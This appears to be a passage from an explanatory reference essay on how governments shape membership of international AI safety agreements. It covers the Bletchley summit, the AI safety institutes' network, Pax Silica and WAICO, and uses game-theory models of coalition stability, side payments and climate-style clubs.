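# How states influence the coalitions behind international AI safety agreements

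## What are the coalitions behind AI safety agreements, and how can a state influence them?

An international AI safety agreement is an arrangement in which governments promise one another to study, report or reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. So far, such promises have mostly come from particular groups of countries. The states that negotiate, sign or carry out an agreement together form a coalition, which sometimes includes other bodies such as the European Union. A state that has not joined is a non-party. Governments work to control who joins through invitations, founding rules and different types of membership. This practice is called selective inclusion.

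### Frontier AI and the few who build it

Most of the diplomacy concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because these systems keep improving, an agreement that sets a fixed technical threshold soon becomes outdated. Governments may also define frontier AI in ways that outsiders cannot check. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US executive order in June 2026 set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". A foreign government would struggle to match its own list to the American one.

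The dangers of AI cross borders in several ways. Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern and warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). An attacker can use a model built in one country against hospitals or banks in another. Once somebody has copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall them. Because companies compete internationally, a government that makes its own companies test for longer may fear that foreign ones will overtake them. A government could also mistake an AI accident for an attack. The United States and China have discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents,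 to keep incidents or misunderstandings from growing into national security crises, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Very few actors can cause or fix these problems. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, estimated in 2026 that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%. There are also few leading developers. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with five of them to evaluate models before release: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

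A few companies dominate some steps in the supply of AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced of them, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. So some middle powers (states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the United States nor China) have leverage over frontier AI even though they build little of it.

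Given these numbers, a small coalition seems preferable, since two governments could settle most of what happens at the frontier. The objection is that everyone else has to live with the result. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", in remarks carried by Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). International relations scholars call the broad approach multilateralism and the narrow one minilateralism. Multilateralism, in the classic definition that Natorski adopts, is the coordination of relations among three or more states under general principles of conduct, and in practice it aims to be comprehensive and non-discriminatory. Minilateralism includes only the few states that the organisers think necessary, while a coalition of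 the willing includes any state ready to act. Natorski finds that many AI frameworks exist but only a few states take part continuously in the most significant ones.

### What each legal form binds a state to do

A treaty is a written agreement under international law. A state that ratifies a treaty (confirms it through its own constitutional procedure) is obliged to the other parties to carry it out once it is in force, and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. If a state has signed but not yet decided whether to ratify, its only obligation is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

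The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party may choose to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. No party has to apply the treaty to the protection of its national security, so parties can exclude much of what worries governments about frontier AI.

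Whether an agreement is binding is therefore a poor guide to its depth, meaning how far it requires states to do what they would not have done anyway. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, is also based on a treaty (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the main terms as a seat in Shanghai, respect for the UN Charter, and the aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no limit on what members may build.

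A political declaration creates no legal duty, although a government that ignores one may lose standing with its partners. In the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, for example, the United States and nine partners from Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, called the protection of sensitive technology "a shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups. The full text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, contains no deadline, no penalty and no way for the parties to check that the others keep their word. Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" (SI) as its official term for AI, and a footnote in the declaration explains that for some participants the phrase refers to artificial intelligence. In these documents it does not mean machines beyond human ability.

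Some cooperation takes place between agencies rather than whole governments. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The British institute now has "security" in its name, and the American one has been renamed CAISI. Institutes in a network can compare test methods or run a joint evaluation without a new treaty, but each can promise only what its budget and mandate allow, and its government can change both. The US executive order of June 2026 had the Treasury and two security agencies lead on early access to frontier models, and left CAISI's parent body with a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues think it is unclear whether this arrangement will connect to CAISI's testing at all.

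Governments commit to least when they join a dialogue, because they agree only to attend and talk. The commitment can also be short. The UN General Assembly has so far given its Global Dialogue on AI Governance a mandate for just one more session, in New York in May 2027. Dialogues can still lead to firmer working arrangements. The incident mechanism between Washington and Beijing would be a modest one, but it was not yet operational in mid-November 2026, and VOA described the two sides as still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

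Scholars often sort these agreements into hard law, which is binding, and soft law, which is not. States can agree on soft law quickly and abandon it just as easily. For example, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, created the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's chairmanship in 2023. It has voluntary principles, a code of conduct for AI developers, and a framework under which companies report on their own practices. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026. A month later, the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations. None mentioned the process, and no government broke a promise by leaving it out.

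### The main groupings

The table shows the main groupings as of early December 2026. Membership changes between meetings, so each count is dated. The counts for the summit series, the institutes' network, the Hiroshima Friends Group and the Council of Europe convention are from the first signing or launch, and some have grown since. The Friends Group consists of the G7 members and other governments that support the Hiroshima process, and joining it creates no legal duties. REAIM is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

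| Grouping | Convenor | Members | United States | China | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Rotating host: UK, South Korea, France, India | 28 states and the EU at Bletchley (November 2023) | Signed at Bletchley, declined in Paris (2025) | Signed at Bletchley and in Paris | Political declarations |
| Network of AI safety institutes | United States | 9 states and the EU (November 2024) | Yes | No | Network of agencies |
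| REAIM | Rotating host: Netherlands, South Korea, Spain | 45 states behind the 2026 text (July 2026) | Not behind the 2026 text | Not behind the 2026 text | Political declarations |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Japan, as G7 chair | G7 and the EU; 49 countries and regions in the Friends Group (May 2024) | Yes | No | Voluntary principles, company code and reporting |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Council of Europe | 10 signatories, including the EU (September 2024) | Signed | No | Treaty |
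| UN Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | 193 states (July 2026) | Yes, at working level | Yes | Dialogue |
| Pax Silica | US State Department | 25 signatories, including the EU (August 2026) | Yes | No | Political declaration |
| WAICO | China | 29 founding members (July 2026) | No | Yes | Treaty creating an organisation |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | 2 | Yes | Yes | Dialogue |

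Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Italy joins the Pax Silica* (2026) records that Italy joined at the end of July, which fits the total of 25 in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington think tank. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports a signature on behalf of the Union, so the EU counts as one signatory, although Germany, Greece and others also signed for themselves.

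The total of 29 countries in WAICO is secure, but the list of names is less certain. A complete list appears in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* by Supercar Blondie, a site known mainly for covering cars. That list has ten African and twelve Asian states, counting China as Asian, which matches the regional split in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The REAIM figure comes from the names in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which is the host's own register.

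Neither of the two treaties includes both the United States and China. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention, and China founded WAICO. Both countries take part in the summit series, the UN dialogue and their bilateral talks, but these produce only declarations or discussion. Not all the groupings deal with safety in the narrow sense. Pax Silica is about securing supply chains, but it is in the table because some of its members make or finance the hardware on which any limit on frontier AI would probably depend.

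The groupings also overlap. Kazakhstan signed up to both Pax Silica and WAICO. If the published list is right, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal helped found WAICO in the same year they endorsed the REAIM text alongside most of Western Europe.

### The means of influence

A government that wants a coalition to look a certain way has nine main tools:

- Invitation: the host decides who comes to the meeting at which the text takes shape.
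- Founding rules: the drafters write down who may join, who votes, and what a newcomer must accept.
- Observer status: a state or organisation gets a seat in the room without the full rights or commitments of a member.
- Side payments: a state receives a benefit, such as money, chips, training or market access, in return for joining or staying.
- Pressure: a government threatens or imposes a cost, such as a tariff or an export restriction, on a state that makes the unwanted choice.
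- Issue linkage: negotiators make a concession on AI depend on a concession about something else, such as trade or defence.
- Choice of forum: a government takes the subject to the body whose membership and rules suit it, or sets up a new one.
- Choice of delegates: a government signals how much a meeting matters, and limits what its people can agree to, by whom it sends.
- Unofficial talks: experts meet outside formal negotiations, either together with officials (Track 1.5) or on their own (Track II), while talks between governments are Track I.

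In practice the tools overlap. When France hosted the G7 at Évian, it used its right of invitation to bring in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners, and it put AI executives at a working lunch with the leaders. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) announced that Estonia had become an observer in Pax Silica and had signed a separate declaration on AI on the same day, which let the country take part without full membership. A state's choice of delegates can be just as revealing. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to the UN dialogue in Geneva, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handled the emergency mechanism with China and discussed it with Vice Premier He Lifeng.

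Side payments are hard to prove, even when there is reason to suspect them. In July 2026 the State Department invited bids for projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system that would speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals. The pilot is to run with the ports and customs of Panama, which had joined Pax Silica only days earlier. The pilot could be a reward for joining, but Panama could equally have been chosen because a great deal of cargo passes through it.

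These coalitions are mostly tools for governments, even when companies and campaigners take part. Natorski argues that states keep the decisive say over agendas, negotiations and the implementation of soft-law commitments, however open the meetings look. He draws on public documents and his attendance at UN and REAIM events up to mid-2025, so his evidence predates the lunch at Évian.

Small states can use some of these methods too. In 2026, the permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the UN dialogue, and chairs influence what a meeting discusses and how its results are written up. Both countries had attached themselves to Pax Silica less than two weeks before the session opened.

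## Why would a state join, stay out or leave?

Invitations, payments and threats influence a state by changing what it expects to gain or lose. Economists have studied this calculation most closely for environmental treaties. When one country cuts its emissions, every country benefits, including those that cut nothing. No outside authority can make a sovereign state join a treaty, and a state that has joined can usually leave. An agreement of this kind lasts only while its members find it in their interest to stay, so it has to be what *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) calls self-enforcing.

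AI safety has some of the same features. A government that requires its developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons protects people in other countries too, but its own country bears the cost.

### The standard model

Most later work builds on Barrett's paper and on Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993). In the standard model, each state first decides whether to join, without knowing what the others will decide. Then all the states choose how much effort to make. Members act as if they were a single state and choose the effort that is best for the group. Each outsider chooses what is best for itself, taking everyone else's effort as given.

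A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). Economists first used these conditions to study price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). Cartels face a similar problem because a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without having to cut its output.

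*International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997) defines a coalition as profitable if each member does at least as well as it would if nobody cooperated. Many profitable coalitions are still unstable, because a member that is thinking of leaving expects the others to carry on without it, and so compares membership with free-riding on their cooperation.

### Ten identical states

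Suppose there are ten identical states. Each unit of effort by any state gives all ten a benefit of 1. A state that makes q units of effort bears a cost of q²/2, so each extra unit costs it more than the one before. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a version of this example, based on Barrett's work, with payoffs 400 times as large.

An outsider counts only the benefit to itself, so it chooses the effort q that maximises q − q²/2, which is q = 1. In a coalition of s states, a unit of effort is worth s to the group, so each member chooses q = s. Total effort is then s² from the members plus 10 − s from the outsiders. Each member gets this total minus s²/2 for its own effort, which leaves s²/2 + 10 − s. An outsider gets the same total minus only 0.5.

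If nobody cooperates, every state gets 9.5. The table shows what happens in coalitions of different sizes.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 22 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 51.5 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

The coalition stops growing at three members because in a coalition of four, each member gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving. In a coalition of three, each member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves.

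A state that leaves the coalition of four reduces its effort from 4 to 1 and saves 7.5 in costs. The other three members then consider only three states' interests, so each reduces its effort from 4 to 3. Total effort falls from 22 to 16, which reduces the leaver's benefit by 6, so it gains 1.5 overall. A state that leaves the coalition of ten saves 49.5 and loses only 18. The cut in the remaining members' effort is the only punishment in the model. It is credible because making the cut is in their own interest, but as the coalition grows, the loss it imposes on a leaver rises more slowly than the cost of membership.

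A state's gain from leaving a coalition of s members is (s − 1)(s − 3)/2. This gain does not depend on the total number of states, so the limit would still be three members in a world of 190 states.

A coalition of three raises the combined payoff of all ten states only from 95 to 143, while full cooperation would bring 500. Each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5 and each member gets 11.5, so every state would prefer that three others form the coalition. The FAO chapter acknowledges that it is not obvious how such a group would get started.

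The general pattern matters more than the exact number three. The FAO chapter shows that, with other benefit and cost functions, a stable coalition can include anywhere from no states to all of them. But in the version of the model that allows very large coalitions, they form only when cooperation would change little.

A more serious doubt concerns what a state expects to happen after it leaves. A member of the ten-state coalition would stay if its exit would collapse the whole agreement, because it would get 50 by staying and 9.5 by leaving. But this threat is not credible, because the nine remaining members could carry on and get 41.5 each. Some later models assume that states look several moves ahead. In a coalition of eight, for example, each member might expect its own exit to set off others until only five remained. Staying is worth 34 and leaving would bring 29.5, so all eight stay.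 The pessimistic result therefore depends partly on how short-sighted governments are, which the theory cannot settle.

### Side payments and clubs

A larger coalition will hold only if someone increases what members get or reduces what outsiders get. The last column of the table shows the smallest members-only benefit that would hold each coalition together. Each member must get at least 1.5 in a coalition of four states and 31.5 in a coalition of ten. A benefit of 31.5 is more than three times what a state gets with no agreement.

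One way to enlarge a coalition is for existing members to pay a newcomer to join. When a fourth state joins a coalition of three, each original member gains 2.5, while the newcomer loses 1.5. If each of the three pays the newcomer 0.5, the newcomer breaks even and they are still better off by 2. But any one of the three could then stop paying, leave, and get 15.5 instead of 13.5. Carraro and Siniscalco therefore concluded in 1993 that payments can enlarge a coalition only when combined with some form of commitment. With enough commitment, they found, payments could even bring in every country.

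A club avoids part of this problem because its members share a benefit that they can deny to outsiders. Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) lists four conditions for a successful club: there is something worth sharing, each member gains even after paying its dues, members can exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves, and no member wants to leave. His proposed club would agree on a minimum carbon price, for instance $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that stayed out. In his calculations, coalitions without penalties were stable only if they did very little to cut emissions. With a fairly low tariff, participation was high when the agreed carbon price was about $50 or less.

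The tariff works because it is separate from climate policy, so members can punish an outsider without polluting more themselves. Negotiators can achieve something similar by linking the agreement to research. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes models in which a country that refuses to cooperate on the environment also loses the benefits of joint research. In AI, the benefit reserved for members might be chips, early access to frontier models, or warnings about newly discovered vulnerabilities. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that access to frontier AI could encourage states to take part in a governance regime, though this is more speculative than the rest of its argument. Several proposals for AI safety coalitions have borrowed the club design.

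Penalties work only if states believe they will be carried out. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Some members may lose by imposing them. For example, if a coalition cuts off chip sales to an outsider, the member whose companies sell the chips bears most of the loss.

Offering access to a frontier model as a reward raises a problem more specific to AI. Access is valuable to a government for the same reasons that make the model dangerous, so the coalition may spread the capability it wanted to contain. Ho and colleagues raise this as an obstacle to distributing advanced systems widely. Training, safe applications or help with testing would carry less risk, but might also be worth less to the recipient.

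The members of an agreement may not want it to grow. Carraro and Siniscalco consider a case where members share technology that gives them an edge over competitors. The edge shrinks as more countries acquire the technology, so beyond a certain size the existing members do better by turning new ones away. Some states then remain outside because they prefer to, and others because they are not allowed in. This is a problem for a safety agreement, because the founders have a reason to withhold the benefit most likely to attract a reluctant state.

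### Depth against breadth

So far the members have always chosen the effort that is best for the whole group, but they could agree to do less. Suppose all ten states agree on an effort of 2 instead of 10, and the rest stick to 2 even if one leaves. Each state gets 18 by staying and would get 18.5 by leaving, so a benefit of 0.5 reserved for members would keep all of them in. Every state also does better than under the more ambitious coalition of three, where members get 11.5 and outsiders get 15.5. So a broad, modest agreement can beat a narrow, ambitious one, at least where every state's effort counts equally.

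If the required effort is 1, no state wants to leave and all ten comply fully, but each gets 9.5, the same as it would without the agreement.

A group of scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and inferred that enforcement was not very important. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected that states choose which treaties to make, and usually choose ones they can keep. They compared the inference to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. If an orchestra loses three-quarters of its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before, it may simply have switched to easier pieces.

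A country gains more by breaking a deeper treaty, so deterring a breach takes a harsher punishment. In one model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, each side can deter cheating by threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even if each side threatens to end cooperation for good, the deepest cut they can sustain is about 37%.

Governments that promise only to keep discussing AI risks can comply fully without any developer changing its practices. A better test than compliance is to compare what companies did before and after the promise, and to ask whether they were already moving in that direction. This is hard to do in AI because practices change quickly with or without diplomacy.

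Downs, Rocke and Barsoom followed this work in 1998 with *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, on admission standards and the order and speed in which states join. Their argument favours starting with the states that want deep cooperation and admitting others later. The historical evidence is mixed. Gilligan (2004) objects that the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, admitted India when it was among the most protectionist states and gave former colonies easy membership. The founders of the International Monetary Fund also hoped for as many members as possible. A later paper on the trade system, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, considers whether a tradeoff between deeper cooperation and wider membership could develop over time even if none exists at the founding, since cooperation may get harder as more members join and each has to agree.

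The trade-off should be weaker where members can take on different duties. A country with no frontier developers could promise to stop chip smuggling, while the United States and China accepted limits on training. Adding that country would not dilute the limits, though it probably would if all three had to approve one text with the same obligations.

### Where AI departs from the model

A model with ten identical states fits frontier AI poorly, because the United States and China have most of the computing power. Nordhaus finds that when countries differ only in size, those of similar size pair up, the largest with the second-largest, and he suggests that the 2014 US-China climate agreement may be an example. A small stable coalition is less disappointing if its members have most of the computing power.

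Even if the United States and China cooperated perfectly, they might do too little from everyone else's point of view. In Nordhaus's model, a country acting alone makes an effort in proportion to its share of the world's damage. The two countries would carry most of the burden of restraint in AI, but much of the harm they prevented would have fallen on people elsewhere. They would have no selfish reason to take that harm into account.

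Membership numbers are also misleading when states are unequal. One of the studies that Grabisch and colleagues review found that large coalitions of unequal countries were stable only if they included countries that contribute little to the common good. An AI agreement with dozens of signatories and few frontier developers might be stable for a similar reason.

The model also assumes that everyone's effort adds up, so a single careless outsider does limited damage. This assumption suits some AI safety work, such as research on test methods, where findings accumulate and one country's contribution remains useful even if another contributes nothing. The assumption suits the release of dangerous models much less well, because one capable developer may undo the restraint of all the others.

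If safety depended entirely on the least careful state with frontier capability, free riding would lose its appeal, because a member that relaxed its standards would lower its own safety along with everyone else's. But no state would have a reason to restrain itself until all the capable ones did, so any of them could block the agreement or demand large concessions for joining. The number of states able to build a given dangerous system could also grow every year, so a coalition that includes them all may not do so for long. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years.

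The model's biggest departure from reality is probably that it leaves out competition. Its states care only about the shared good and their own costs, so they lose nothing when a rival gets ahead. Real governments do fear being overtaken in AI, and Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. In the example's stable coalition of three, members gain nothing from staying, so any competitive loss would make them leave. A stable pair would break up if each member's competitive loss exceeded 0.5. A benefit reserved for members would then have to offset both the competitive loss and the temptation to free-ride. Each member would also want proof that its rival was holding back, whereas the model assumes that members can see each other's effort.

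The last assumption is that states have only one agreement to join. Carraro and Siniscalco review models in which the states that refuse one agreement can sign another among themselves. Several coalitions usually form, and the states never all join a single agreement. The ten states in the example might split into three groups of three, with one left over. Each group member would get 23.5, about twice as much as in a lone coalition of three, because all the groups contribute to the same total.

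Pax Silica and WAICO only loosely resemble the rival coalitions in the model. A state in the model can belong to only one coalition, but Kazakhstan signed up to both. More importantly, the model's rival groups help each other whether they mean to or not, while rival AI groupings could just as easily push each other to build faster. Carraro and Siniscalco themselves regarded the extension to unequal countries as very preliminary.

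### Admission by political alignment

Real organisations choose their members, often for reasons that have little to do with the task, whereas the standard model lets any state join if it wants to. Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) that membership is selective in this way. In an interview with Genieser in *Members Only*, she compares such organisations to golf clubs, which have hidden rules and require sponsors, rather than to football teams, which pick players on performance.

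Founders of international organisations tend to write vague entry rules on purpose, according to *Who Joins the Club?*, Davis's (2025) summary of her book. A typical organisation admits new members by a vote, and few check applicants against fixed standards. This lets existing members admit friends quickly and ask more of rivals. In her analysis of more than 200 multilateral economic organisations, states were significantly more likely to belong to one if they were politically aligned with its other members, whether she measured alignment by alliances or by voting at the UN. Trade ties also made membership more likely. Being Cold War allies helped Japan and South Korea enter the trade regime, while China and the Soviet Union stayed outside for decades.

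Membership can also be a reward in itself. Stone (2023) highlights some historical examples in a review of Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs*. Mexico and South Korea wanted to join the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, because it was prestigious and they expected to pay less interest on their foreign debt. Japan joined the Universal Postal Union in 1877 partly to establish itself as a sovereign country. Status is a side payment that requires the club to hand over little, but as Davis points out, it gives members little leverage over what a newcomer does.

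Davis reports that exit and expulsion are both rare, although the standard model makes leaving look attractive. One reason may be that governments value their association with the other members, which they would lose by leaving. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom offer another explanation, that a state has no need to leave an agreement that requires little of it. Both could be true, and a low rate of exit is consistent with either.

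Stone accepts that alignment and membership are strongly correlated, but doubts that the correlation establishes the cause. Allies often share values and economic systems as well as security interests. A rival may also be absent because it never applied. For most organisations, researchers can see only when a country joined, so they cannot separate its decision to apply from the members' decision to admit it. The trade regime is an exception because both steps are recorded, and there alliances predict both who applies and who gets in.

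If AI groupings follow this pattern, they will mostly bring together governments that already trust one another. That makes agreement easier and reduces the fear of cheating, but it also tends to leave out the rival whose restraint would matter most. Davis's evidence comes mainly from economic bodies, though, and Carnegie (2024) argues in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* that security organisations may work differently because constraining a rival can be their whole purpose, as in arms control. A trade club can deliver most of its benefits to members without including an adversary, but an agreement to limit frontier AI would lose much of its point if either the United States or China stayed out.

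## How do host governments decide whom to include?

Davis argues that organisations mostly admit their political friends. By that logic, China would have had little chance of a seat at the first AI safety meetings that Western governments organised. Britain nevertheless invited China to Bletchley Park in November 2023. A year later, the United States gathered the founding members of a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, and China was not among them. Most of the San Francisco group had already met on the second day at Bletchley, so the two decisions are less contradictory than they look.

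### Britain's invitation to China

The British government's main argument for inviting China was that it is too capable in AI to ignore. HuffPost UK quotes Foreign Secretary James Cleverly as saying that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak agreed. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) also points to more self-interested motives: Britain wanted to lead on AI governance, and a Chinese delegation would add weight to a summit that several G7 leaders were going to miss.

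The loudest opposition came from Sunak's own party. City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* reports that his predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him the week before the summit and asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and that nobody could reasonably expect China to keep to what it agreed at such a summit. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* reports that she also cited Britain's 2020 decision to remove equipment from the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought that engaging with China only made Britain look weak.

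Truss's doubt about China's good faith would have mattered more if the summit had been drafting obligations, but the declaration required almost nothing, so it was hard to cheat on. Her security concern was more serious because governments and companies at the summit would also discuss how to test unreleased models. Britain could address this by keeping China out of certain sessions.

China had some leverage because it could embarrass the host by staying away. In October 2023, the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips. A day later, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that, according to Chatham House, opposed "unilateral coercive measures". China had accepted the British invitation, but LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023) reported that on 26 October Sunak still could not say for certain that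 Chinese officials would come.

China did attend. Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the first plenary session and presented Xi's initiative, according to China Daily, a state newspaper. That day, China joined 27 other states and the EU in agreeing to the Bletchley Declaration. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes a passage in which the signatories name two sources of danger from frontier AI: deliberate misuse of the models and developers' failure to control them. The signatories agreed to take a common approach to identifying the risks and finding ways to reduce them.

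On the second day of the summit, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of what his government called "like-minded" senior representatives, including the US vice president and the president of the European Commission. Ten states, the EU and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, backed a statement on safety testing. China is not among the backers listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The chair's summary of the summit (UK government, 2023) describes the deal as state-led testing of the next generation of models before their release.

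Wu did not appear at any public event that day or in the group photograph, so journalists asked why Britain had excluded China. His ministry then said he had attended the ministerial meeting, as Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported, but Britain had not acknowledged his presence. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of like-minded countries. Reuters suggested two other possible reasons: Wu was junior to the other attendees, and Britain may have wanted to show a united front when China did not support the testing agreement.

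China joined the coalition that acknowledged the danger of AI but did not join the agreement to test for it. It is unclear whether Britain withheld that agreement from China or China turned it down. The Chinese ministry would not explain, and a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries.

### From Bletchley to the institutes' network

Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety institutes at the summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues point out that none of the three has regulatory powers. The institutes depend on companies for access to unreleased models, so they have to show that they can keep secrets.

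Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. At an online session on 21 May, the leaders of ten states and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The same group had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. The leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to develop a network "among key partners", but did not define a key partner or set conditions for becoming one. Their institutes might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents, and build tests together.

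China did not attend the leaders' session, although British officials said it was taking part in the wider summit (Landi, 2024, *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests*). The Chinese company Zhipu signed a set of safety commitments alongside Western developers the same day. The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries adopted a separate statement, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), which lists Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among others, but not China.

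The institutes' network held its founding meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its membership differed slightly from the Seoul list:

| State or body | Seoul statement, May 2024 | Founding of the network, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, through the European Commission |
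| Germany, Italy | Yes | Only through the EU |
| Kenya | No | Yes |
| China | No | No |

The change had become public in September, when US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the initial members. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kenya took the last place instead of Italy and Germany, but gives no reason. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, note that the EU represented both countries. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the EU also represents France, which kept its own seat.

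France may have kept its seat because two of its research institutions had set up an AI evaluation programme in May 2024. Germany did not decide to create an institute until June 2026, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). But Kenya and Australia joined without having said whether they would create one, so having an institute was not a condition of entry. Kenya was the only African member and the only developing country in the group. The founders probably wanted at least one such member, because they had made "inclusion" one of the network's four tasks.

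The other three tasks in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) are research on the risks of advanced systems, joint testing, and guidance on shared ways of interpreting the results. Most of the members' plans for these tasks are qualified with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each institute could decide how much to share.

The network's founding members had unequal budgets. CSIS put the British institute's at about £50 million ($65 million) a year, while most of the others had around $10 million. The network had no secretariat, and the British and American institutes did much of the organising. CSIS wanted members to have influence in proportion to what they contributed, which would have left those two in charge.

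The American contribution soon became uncertain. The US institute was the network's first chair, but its director resigned shortly after President Trump took office in January 2025. The United States had committed $11 million to the network, $3.8 million of it through the US Agency for International Development, which the new administration largely dismantled. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report this in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025, the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name.

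The network also changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also makes it easier for the United States to stay, although British officials did not mention this.

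The ten members were still the same in July 2026, when they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, keeping records, and getting a model to show the full extent of its abilities. The members plan to work next on evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Their agreements so far are mostly about methods, and they have not agreed on which models are too dangerous to release.

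### Degrees of membership

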